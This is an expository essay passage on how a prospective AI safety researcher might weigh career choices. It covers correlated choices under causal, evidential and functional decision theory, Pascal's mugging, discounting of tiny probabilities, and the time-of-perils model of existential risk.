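It also helps to write down your own estimate before reading anyone else's or asking an AI model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with help from AI. The metaphors stayed nearly as varied as usual when people came up with the ideas and the AI refined them, but became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. Estimating a probability is a different task, but seeing someone else's number first could easily make people's estimates more alike too.

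After reading other people's views, a person should keep their own impression separate from their *all-things-considered view*, the estimate they reach after adjusting toward those views. Someone whose impression is 3 percent might move to 10 percent on learning that several well-informed colleagues say 20 percent. They can act on the 10 percent, but they should give both numbers when answering a colleague or a survey. If they give only the 10 percent, anyone who combines it with the colleagues' estimates will count the colleagues' opinions twice.

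A 2026 essay argues that people who merely defer to forecasts make those forecasts worse. Its author had been so impressed by the experts' knowledge that they half-seriously considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around that person's forecast. They came to think this was a mistake, partly because surveys and prediction markets depend on participants forming their views independently. If 90 of 100 equally good forecasters copy the average of the other ten, the overall average seems to combine 100 views but contains only ten people's information. Its typical error is about three times what it would be if all 100 had worked independently.

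Each of the 90 still gets a more accurate estimate by copying than by working alone, so nobody has much selfish reason to stop copying. The essay recommends choosing carefully whom to trust and learning the reasons for their beliefs, so that a person can change their mind when the evidence changes. It doesn't ask everyone to work out AI forecasts from nothing, which would often go badly.

In the interviews, the engineer can ask people for their own impressions before mentioning anyone else's, and then ask where each estimate came from. If ten people say that AI companies rarely adopt outside research, and eight of them heard it from the same former employee, the engineer has at most three sources and should call that employee next.

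## When many people make the same choice

The estimates so far count only one engineer's choice. But many other people are reading the same arguments about AI safety and considering similar jobs, and some of them will probably be convinced too. A *correlated choice* is one that tends to match other people's because they reason in similar ways. Agreement is weaker evidence for a belief when people share the same errors, but reasoning alike might make a single choice count for more. Some philosophers think a person should take these matching choices into account even when nobody influences anyone else.

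### Alice and Sue

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have broken into their employer's payment system. Nobody can authorize a payment to themselves, so each has authorized $1 million for the other. Just before the money goes out, a new policy lets employees pay themselves up to $1,000. Each can now cancel the other's $1 million payment and pay herself $1,000 instead. They can't communicate, they care only about their own money, and neither can ever punish the other. The table shows how much Alice receives.

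| | Sue cooperates (leaves Alice's million alone) | Sue defects (takes $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Followers of *causal decision theory* consider only what an action causes. Alice can't affect Sue's decision, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever Sue does, so on this view she should defect. If Sue reasons the same way, they each get $1,000, when they could each have had $1 million by cooperating.

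Followers of *evidential decision theory* count whatever they should expect if they take the action, including things it doesn't cause. If Alice and Sue are very alike, Alice's cooperation is a sign that Sue will cooperate too. The causal theorist weights each outcome by P(outcome | do(action)), and the evidential theorist by P(outcome | action). On the evidential view, Alice gains from cooperating if

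[P(Sue cooperates | Alice cooperates) − P(Sue cooperates | Alice defects)] × $1,000,000

is more than $1,000. A difference of just over 0.1 percentage points is enough.

A driver who can see a clear sky learns nothing about the weather from deciding to switch on the windshield wipers, so an evidential theorist needn't treat that decision as a sign of rain. Alice, by contrast, has no other way of finding out what Sue will do.

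Policy-based theories are a third approach. In *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, a person asks what would happen if their way of making the decision gave everyone who uses it one answer rather than another. If Alice and Sue are near-copies who would reason through the problem in the same steps, Alice should treat her decision as determining what both of them do, and cooperate.

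Functional and evidential theorists can disagree when one player already knows what the other chose. Suppose Sue goes first, after accurately predicting how Alice would respond, and Alice sees that Sue has cooperated. An evidential theorist in Alice's position would defect and take the extra $1,000, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about Sue's. A functional theorist would still cooperate, because Sue would not have cooperated with someone whose policy was to defect.

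*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* (2020), by Preston Greene and Ben Levinstein, also proposes changing the decision theory. The aim is to take the question "What if everybody did that?" seriously while still judging individual acts by their consequences. Glover thought the question unhelpful because the answer depends on how one describes "that". On a policy-based view, "everybody" includes only the people who would reach their decision in the same way.

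### Counting twenty-one people

Suppose that 1,000 other engineers are considering a similar move, and that the engineer's decision to move raises the probability that each of them moves by two percentage points, compared with a decision to stay. (Both numbers are invented.) For an evidential theorist, the effect is that of

1 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 21 people.

Neal has a simple model of how such a correlation could arise. Alice doesn't know what share of people like her would cooperate. If she knows as much as someone who has watched n of them decide, half each way, her own choice is one more observation. The probability that Sue cooperates is then 1/(n + 1) higher if Alice cooperates than if she doesn't. A difference of two percentage points therefore corresponds to having watched 49 people. On the evidential view, Alice should cooperate unless she knows about as much as someone who has watched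 1,000.

The engineer expected to avert 0.72 microdooms, after allowing for a 10 percent chance of doing equal harm, or to save about 40 lives by staying put and donating instead. The correlation between the engineer's choice and other people's multiplies both figures.

| | One engineer | 21 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected present lives saved by moving | 5,760 | 120,960 |
| Lives that donations would have saved | 40 | 840 |
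| Ratio | 144 | 144 |

If each additional person achieves as much as the last, and the engineer cares equally about everyone, the ratio of benefits to downsides stays the same. Causal and evidential theorists then give the engineer the same advice. Correlation also doesn't make a move worthwhile if its downsides outweigh its benefits, because the same would be true for all 21 people.

### Cases where the correlation changes the answer

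Thresholds can make the ratio depend on how many people act. Suppose that two researchers at an AI laboratory each do safety work there that averts 3 microdooms. If both leave, the company has to postpone a dangerous model, which averts 10 microdooms. If only one leaves, the company carries on and merely loses that person's safety work. Each researcher thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of leaving if they themselves leave, and a 10 percent chance if they stay. Measured against both staying, the evidential values in microdooms averted are

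leaving: 0.5 × 10 − 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

staying: −0.1 × 3 = −0.3.

An evidential theorist would leave. A causal theorist assigns the same probability to the other researcher leaving whether or not they leave themselves. If each researcher initially has a 1 in 6 chance of leaving, which fits the other figures, leaving changes the result by 10/6 − 3, a loss of about 1.3 microdooms, so a causal theorist would stay. In practice, the two researchers could talk and agree to leave, which both theories would recommend.

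In the logarithmic model of the AI safety field, 21 people joining the existing 1,100 would achieve 20.8 times as much as one, so diminishing returns matter little here. A shortage of jobs would matter more. If all 21 give up the same amount to retrain but employers can pay only ten of them, the group gives up 21 times as much as one person would to achieve ten times as much.

The correlation matters most for people who count only what they themselves give up. Suppose a selfish supporter of the ballot measure on AI audits would gain $1,000 if it passed, and voting takes $10 worth of time. One vote has a 1 in 2 million chance of deciding the result, so it is worth a twentieth of a cent to the voter. But if each of a million like-minded supporters is two percentage points more likely to vote when this one does, that amounts to 20,000 votes. The measure's chance of passing then rises by about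 one percentage point, which is worth $10 to the voter and just covers the time. An impartial voter would also have to count the other 20,000 people's time and everyone's benefits.

### Voters who take their own vote as a sign

Some people seem to think this way about voting. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. According to the study notes in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined supporting Party A in a country with 4 million supporters of each of two parties and 4 million independent voters. In one version, the theory was that both parties' supporters would turn out equally, so the independents would decide the result. In the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

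One vote has the same causal effect under both theories. But a Party A supporter who votes can take this as a sign that other supporters will vote, which is good news only under the theory that their turnout decides the election. More students said they would vote under that theory. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. That belief is a mistake about causes, and an evidential theorist need not hold it. An objection on Wikisum is that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire.

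In another experiment, Quattrone and Tversky measured behavior by having 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold better after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it worse. In the second test, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was associated with long life. Holding an arm in the water for more or less time can't lengthen anyone's life, and choosing the time to get a good result makes the test useless as evidence of life expectancy.

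In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many people defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they know what the other player chose, whether that was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperate if they don't know. Shafir and Tversky attribute this to a failure to think through each possibility, and discuss it as "quasi-magical thinking". An evidential theorist could defend the same pattern, because once a person knows what the other player did, their own choice is no longer evidence about it. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so the experiments can't settle which is right.

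### The causal theorist's objection

Neal thinks Alice should defect because her choice doesn't cause Sue's. If embezzlers from one population meet in random pairs, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. Cooperators can end up richer on average if there are several populations, some more cooperative than others, and people meet only members of their own. But Alice can't choose which population she comes from, just as the participants in the cold-water experiment couldn't choose what kind of heart they had.

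The evidential theorist replies that Alice doesn't know which population she comes from and has to act on what she can expect. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) notes that philosophers have nearly always assumed that the only effects that matter are those that depend on a person's action, and examines the evidential alternative for cases where one contribution makes no difference. People who are similar enough can each expect a better outcome if they contribute, even when no single contribution causes it.

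Another objection is that if Alice already notices a strong inclination to cooperate, that inclination gives her the evidence about Sue, and carrying out the decision adds no more. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that Alice and Sue may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination, and Alice can find out where that deliberation leads only by finishing it.

Neal also describes an election in which evidential reasoning looks much less attractive. You are tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. You support the liberal candidate. Your decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but it isn't evidence about anyone else. Since most conscientious people support the conservative, evidential decision theory gives you a reason to stay at home. Many people will find this bizarre,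 which weakens the appeal to common sense that made cooperation between Alice and Sue look reasonable. A committed evidential theorist can accept the result, so the example doesn't refute the theory.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Philosophers have argued about causal and evidential decision theory for more than fifty years without agreeing. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right should usually follow evidential decision theory anyway.

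"The Evidentialist's Wager" uses a version of Newcomb's problem as its main example. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, foresaw that you would take only box B, and is empty if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. The boxes are already filled, so taking both yields one more dose than taking only box B, and a causal theorist would take both. An evidential theorist treats the choice as evidence of what was predicted, so taking only box B has an expected value of 9.9 lives, which is 8.8 more than the 1.1 expected from taking both.

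Someone who is 99 percent confident in causal decision theory would still take both boxes if these were the only lives at stake, since 0.99 × 1 is far more than 0.01 × 8.8. But suppose that 1,025 other people face the same problem, and that taking only box B raises by one percentage point the probability that each of them does so. The evidential stakes are then

8.8 × (1 + 1,025 × 0.01) = 99 lives.

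The causal stakes are still one life, so 0.01 × 99 now equals 0.99 × 1. With any more people, the altruist should take only box B. MacAskill and colleagues think there will probably be far more than 1,025 such people, because the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

The argument depends on hedging, or giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably wrong when much more is at stake if it is right. MacAskill and colleagues describe a version in which box A contains only a stick of gum and box B may contain a million doses. Leaving the gum behind seems sensible even for someone who leans toward causal decision theory. In a study they ran, people were more likely to take only box B when the evidential stakes were higher.

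A person who is unsure which theory to follow should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on indefinitely. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

Some people might also reason the same way as the decision maker but want the opposite. In one example, the money in the boxes goes to charity, and taking only box B is better by $9,600 on the evidential view. An evil twin then faces the same choice with half the money and gives it to a cause that undoes the charity's work, so the advantage falls to $4,800. MacAskill and colleagues reply that among a vast number of people, it would be a striking coincidence if the good and evil twins exactly canceled out. This reply seems too quick, because the decision maker needs some reason to think that one group is larger, and someone with no idea which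 it is might expect equal numbers. It is at least plausible, though, that people who reason alike have shared values more often than opposing ones.

If the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of the decision maker, both choices save infinitely many lives, so MacAskill and colleagues compare them within larger and larger regions around the decision maker. They acknowledge that this method can rank one world above another even when every individual fares equally well in both. Any confidence above zero in evidential decision theory would then be enough to make its recommendation decisive, which gives anyone who distrusts the reasoning in Pascal's mugging a reason to distrust this argument too.

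The wager gives the engineer no new reason to move, because the better choice is already the same under both theories. It could change the decision of the two laboratory researchers, for whom leaving is 0.8 microdooms better on the evidential view and about 1.3 worse on the causal one. A researcher who weights each theory by their confidence in it would leave only if they were more than about 63 percent confident in evidential decision theory. If similar pairs elsewhere multiplied the evidential stakes by 21, about 7 percent confidence would be enough.

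### Measuring the correlation

Nobody has measured how strongly one engineer's choice is correlated with another's, and counting matching decisions would not be enough to do so. Three people may leave the same AI laboratory in one month because the first fears a catastrophe, the second is exhausted and the third wants to start a company. We could learn little about the other two from the first person's reasoning. People who reason identically can also choose differently. An engineer with a sick parent, or with an offer of an excellent job in AI policy, might use the same scenario table and stay in their current job.

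Good data can remove the correlation between people's choices. Suppose half of all groups of engineers move at a rate of 43 percent and half at 57 percent, and within each group people decide independently. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of group they belong to should treat their own choice as changing the probability that each other member moves by about two percentage points. If the engineer then learns from a survey that their group's rate is 57 percent, their choice adds no further evidence about the others, and they should count it as one person moving instead of 21. The evidential effect therefore depends on how much the engineer knows as well as on how similar the other people are.

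The relevant group may also be small. If the engineer moves only because of an argument about correlated choices, the decision is mainly evidence about other people whom that argument could persuade. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 have ever thought about it. Even if the engineer's choice raised the probability that each of them moves by 30 percentage points, the expected total would be seven people, including the engineer. Someone who assumes a strong correlation across all 1,000 people is probably applying to the whole group a correlation that holds only within a small part of it.

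### Influence by example

Causal theorists do count other people's choices when one person's choice causes them. If a colleague reads Coxon's posts and resigns as a result, Coxon's resignation caused the colleague's. Jon Benton resigned shortly before Coxon, so Coxon's resignation can't have caused Benton's, though the two may have had similar reasons.

The engineer can separate the two effects by imagining a secret move. People who would have followed the engineer's example would then stay where they are, but people who reason like the engineer would be just as likely to move as before. If the engineer instead tells five friends, and each has a 10 percent chance of moving as a result, the expected number of people who move rises by 0.5 under any of these theories.

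## Whether to act on a very small probability

The engineer expects to avert 0.72 microdooms by moving into AI safety, which means lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 1.4 million. In expectation, the move saves 5,760 present lives, compared with about 40 from keeping the current job and donating. But those 40 lives are fairly certain, while the move will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Some philosophers think a person may treat such a small probability as zero.

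### Pascal's mugging

Their main reason is that maximizing expected value leads to absurd choices when a tiny probability is attached to a large enough payoff. The standard example is *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Here 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger still.

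The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the stranger can name, in a few words, a number of deaths so large that the expected death toll from refusing is immense at any reasonable probability that the threat is real. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain why, and he worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would hand over the money.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can use magic to deliver any reward he promises. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If Pascal had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger would have offered more days.

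The engineer's probability is about 7 billion times as large as Pascal's. Anyone who refuses the mugger by ignoring small probabilities has to specify the threshold below which they ignore them.

### Rounding down to zero

Probability discounting is the policy of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for a puzzle now called the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The game ends on flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds $1 to the expected winnings. The total is therefore infinite, even though half of all players win only $2.

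Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends discounting very small probabilities on the grounds that people live only once. Someone who stakes everything on long shots will probably have a bad life, and has no other lives in which a rare win could make up for the losses. Similar reasoning applies to the engineer, who has only one career.

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, mentions two thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The Count of Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance in the 18th century that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The engineer's 1 in 1.4 million falls below both. Monton would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, which is what the game is worth to someone who ignores everything after the fiftieth flip. This implies a threshold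 of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, far below the engineer's chance.

The choice of which probability to compare with the threshold also matters. If the background probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, nobody would round it down to zero, so someone who ignores only unlikely *outcomes* would still count the engineer's effect, which is the difference between 10 percent and 9.999928 percent. To dismiss that effect, they have to ignore the unlikely *situation* in which the move decides whether the catastrophe happens. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this the No Difference Argument and thinks it fails.

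### A thousand engineers

Suppose that 1,000 engineers face the same choice, and that their effects are equal and add up. Together they would lower the risk by 720 microdooms, or about 1 in 1,400, which is above both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Ten engineers would be enough to pass Condorcet's, and 139 to pass Buffon's. But if each engineer rounds their own effect down to zero, they all stay where they are and donate, saving about 40,000 lives instead of an expected 5.8 million.

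Kosonen makes this objection with an asteroid that many defense systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. The philosopher Richard Chappell's version has a billion missiles, each with an independent 1 in a billion chance of working. If everyone fires, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one missile works. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires, which saves only the cost of the missiles, and the asteroid kills everyone.

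Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small probabilities has to consider what the whole group could achieve. By Kosonen's deliberately low estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is below Buffon's threshold, but the estimate assumes only a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century. If the chance were 5 percent, the same proportional reduction would lower the risk by 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold. A policy of ignoring the group would let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject it.

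Someone who discounts small probabilities can still ask why the group's probability should matter to a person who controls only their own choice. Kosonen offers several possible answers. People may have reasons to act as members of a group, or a person may help to cause a result without being decisive. An evidential decision theorist can also appeal to the correlation between people's choices. The drawback of all these answers is that what someone should do on Earth may then depend on how many people in distant galaxies face similar choices.

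Considering the group doesn't justify paying the mugger. The mugger either has magic powers or doesn't, so a million people handing over their wallets are hardly more likely to be repaid than one. The engineers need to check that their case is different. If all 1,000 were working on a single method with a 1 in a million chance of succeeding, the last few hundred would add almost nothing.

### Where to draw the line

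Monton's threshold and Buffon's differ by a factor of about 200 billion, and it is hard to see how to decide between them. Monton accepts that thresholds vary from person to person, but any threshold makes a person's reasoning change abruptly at that point. Suppose someone is offered one of two free missile launchers, one with a 1 in a billion chance of success and the other with a 1 in 2 billion chance. They should obviously take the first, but if they have rounded both chances down to zero, they have no reason to prefer it.

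The answer can also depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. The chance of an accident on a drive to the shops might be 1 in 100,000, but the chance of an accident in any one inch of the drive is far smaller. Someone who considers each inch separately will never wear a seat belt. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random number of dollars, from minus one to some very large number. If the top prize is $1 million, each result has a chance of about 1 in a million. Condorcet would ignore each result, although the average prize is about $500,000.

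One repair, called tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at either extreme. That makes Pruss's game worth playing, but it no longer gives the engineer a reason to stay put. Kosonen points out that extinction isn't at an extreme if there is a reasonable chance of both worse and better futures, so a small change in its probability still counts.

Ignoring unlikely situations can lead someone to choose a plan that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, two space programs that cost the same could let humanity survive beyond the billion years left on Earth. Their results depend on which of four events occurs.

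| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 2 billion years | 5 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |
| Program 2 | 2 billion years | 2 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

Program 1 is clearly better. Now suppose someone compares each program with doing nothing, groups events with the same result, and ignores any result with a probability of 2 percent or less. They ignore the 2 percent chance of 5 billion years under Program 1, which leaves an average of 1.03 billion. Under Program 2 they ignore only a 1 percent chance, which leaves 1.04 billion, so they choose Program 2.

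Discounters can also lose money through a series of trades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who uses Buffon's threshold prefers a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a million lives to saving 100 lives for certain. They hold a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning that gamble. The ticket gives them a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving a million lives, which is small enough for them to ignore, so they pay a dollar to swap it for a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 100 lives. If the new ticket wins, they pay another dollar to swap the 100 lives for the gamble. Whether or not it wins, they end up where the original ticket would have left them, but one or two dollars poorer.

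A person who sees the second swap coming can refuse the first, or resolve in advance not to make the second. Monton judges similar choices together as a series. Kosonen still thinks such trades are a hard problem for discounting. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any method of deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore either leads back to taking absurd long shots or produces circular preferences.

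### Recklessness and timidity

Refusing to discount small probabilities also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

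A theory is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. It is *timid* if it sometimes permits refusing a slightly lower chance of a larger payoff, however large that payoff is. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. In a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Suppose a series of tickets starts with a certain benefit, and each later ticket is slightly less likely to pay out than the one before, until the chance is tiny. If a theory isn't timid, each ticket's payoff can be made large enough that the ticket is better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

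Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward that is certain. Timid theories can make the best choice depend on distant events that nobody can affect.

Discounting small probabilities is a form of timidity, but it does little to help the person with the ticket. Someone using Buffon's threshold would accept 9,205 trades before refusing one, leaving them with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night.

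Barrett rejects recklessness in *In Defence of Moderation* and reports that this conviction grows stronger on reflection. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao responds to the general worry about risk by arguing that almost everyone would prefer maximizing expected value as a policy for a long series of moral decisions. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends doing without formal theory when the values become huge, as people did for most of history.

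Every option has some strange implications, so a person can refuse to pay a mugger without having to ignore all small probabilities. The paradox is less helpful at 1 in 1.4 million, where people who agree about the devil's last ticket can still disagree about the engineer.

### Chances and ignorance

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small chances that people understand from small probabilities that express ignorance. A fair roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12, and anyone can work out why. The missiles also have known chances of success, and rounding those down leads to disaster. But nobody has a model that implies one mugger in a billion tells the truth. A person who gives that figure is only expressing how unlikely the claim seems.

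The better case for rounding down concerns this second kind of probability. A ruler marked only in centimeters can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimeters wide. Rethink Priorities argues that if the evidence similarly can't distinguish a probability of 1 in a billion from zero, a person may be allowed to treat them alike. The threshold then depends on the quality of the evidence, which makes it less arbitrary. The rules for good decisions stay the same below the threshold, but people lack the information to apply them.

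Monton imagines a mugger who promises you $1 billion, when you put the chance of being paid at 1 in a billion. If you refuse, a second mugger might come along who really would pay you $2 billion. Your choice then depends on whether the chance of that is above or below 1 in 2 billion, which nobody can judge.

Uncertainty about an estimate can also make an action look better than it is. Suppose the engineer thinks the estimate of 0.72 microdooms is equally likely to be right, a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low. The average of 0.0072, 0.72 and 72 is about 24, which makes the move look 34 times as good. Shrinking rough estimates toward a prior corrects for this more gradually than rounding down does.

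Still, not knowing a probability is a weak reason to treat it as zero. Rethink Priorities concedes that rounding down to zero looks reckless if a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing humanity. Rounding down is more reasonable when acting also has a tiny chance of causing harm, such as a chance that terrorists use a stolen missile to steer the asteroid toward Earth.

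The engineer's estimate already allows for possible harm. Some of its steps, such as whether AI companies adopt outside research, can be checked against evidence, but the effect of an adopted method on the chance of catastrophe is much closer to a guess. The estimate is therefore rougher than a roulette player's, but it has far more support than the mugger's promise.

### Pilots, voters and asteroid watchers

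*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that people act on probabilities as small as the engineer's all the time, and that nobody calls this falling for Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure, although each pilot's training averts only a fraction of that risk. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to end civilization, although the chance of one hitting Earth is perhaps 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. People vote in elections where their chance of deciding the result is much lower than 1 in a million.

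The post suggests 1 in a million as a cautious threshold above which worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply. The engineer's probability is just below that threshold, but the combined probability for two engineers would be above it, and the post allows risks to be grouped in any reasonable way.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects to a similar argument about seat belts. Wearing one on a single trip averts a tiny risk, but the habit protects against a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. Wearing seat belts therefore doesn't show that people would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance. This is a fair objection to comparing the engineer with a driver, because the engineer gives up years of work for one chance. Pilots and safety inspectors are a closer match, since most of them will never prevent a disaster themselves, but their professions prevent many.

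AI safety differs from aviation mainly in its evidence. Investigators have counted engine failures over millions of flights, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. One commenter on the post suggested that even a 1 in a trillion chance should count if good statistics support it, and that we should be suspicious of made-up probabilities instead. Another worried about estimating the effect of a year of AI safety research by multiplying five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 170.

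The post's author agreed that this matters, but preferred to reduce the estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the result at face value. That seems right for the engineer. Dividing 5,760 expected lives by 170 leaves about 34, slightly fewer than the 40 the engineer could save by donating. Poor evidence could therefore be a good reason to stay put, even without a rule against acting on small probabilities.

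### Present and future lives

Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today is unlikely to be misled much by minuscule probabilities, because a chance below 1 in 8 billion of saving them all saves less than one life in expectation. Counting everyone who might ever live removes that limit on the expected number of lives saved. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, arguing from the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

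Counting future people can also change which option is better. Kosonen compares two uses of $10,000. A charity that distributes malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives with it, while AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by an estimated 1 in 10 billion, which saves only 0.8 present lives in expectation. AI safety is the better use if future people count and humanity can expect to last at least another 265 years. On the engineer's original estimate, the move is better even if only present people count, but on an estimate reduced to 34 lives, it is better only if future people count too.

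It is tempting to multiply by trillions of future lives at this point. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows why this can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and suppose humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer. At 0.1 percent, it is worth almost a thousand. Surviving the present century secures that century and the chance of later ones, which together are worth v/r. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth

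d × v/r.

The same reduction in risk is worth less when the continuing risk is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a century of human life is worth 10 billion lives. Averting 0.72 microdooms this century is then worth 3.6 million lives if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 36,000 if it is 20 percent. Removing all of this century's risk would never be worth more than v, the value of a single century of human life.

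People who think the risk is high can avoid this conclusion by assuming that it will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows what Thorstad's formula gives for the engineer if the risk per century is 20 percent and later drops to 0.1 percent.

| How long the high risk lasts | Expected lives saved by moving |
|---|---|
| Forever | 36,000 |
| 20 centuries | 140,000 |
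| 5 centuries | 3.0 million |
| This century only | 7.2 million |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Another assumption in the model is that every century is equally valuable. If later centuries are better or more populous, reducing the risk now is worth more, but a high continuing risk reduces that value even more sharply. Anyone who relies on trillions of future lives to justify acting on a very small probability therefore also needs a reason to expect humanity to be much safer after AI than it is now.
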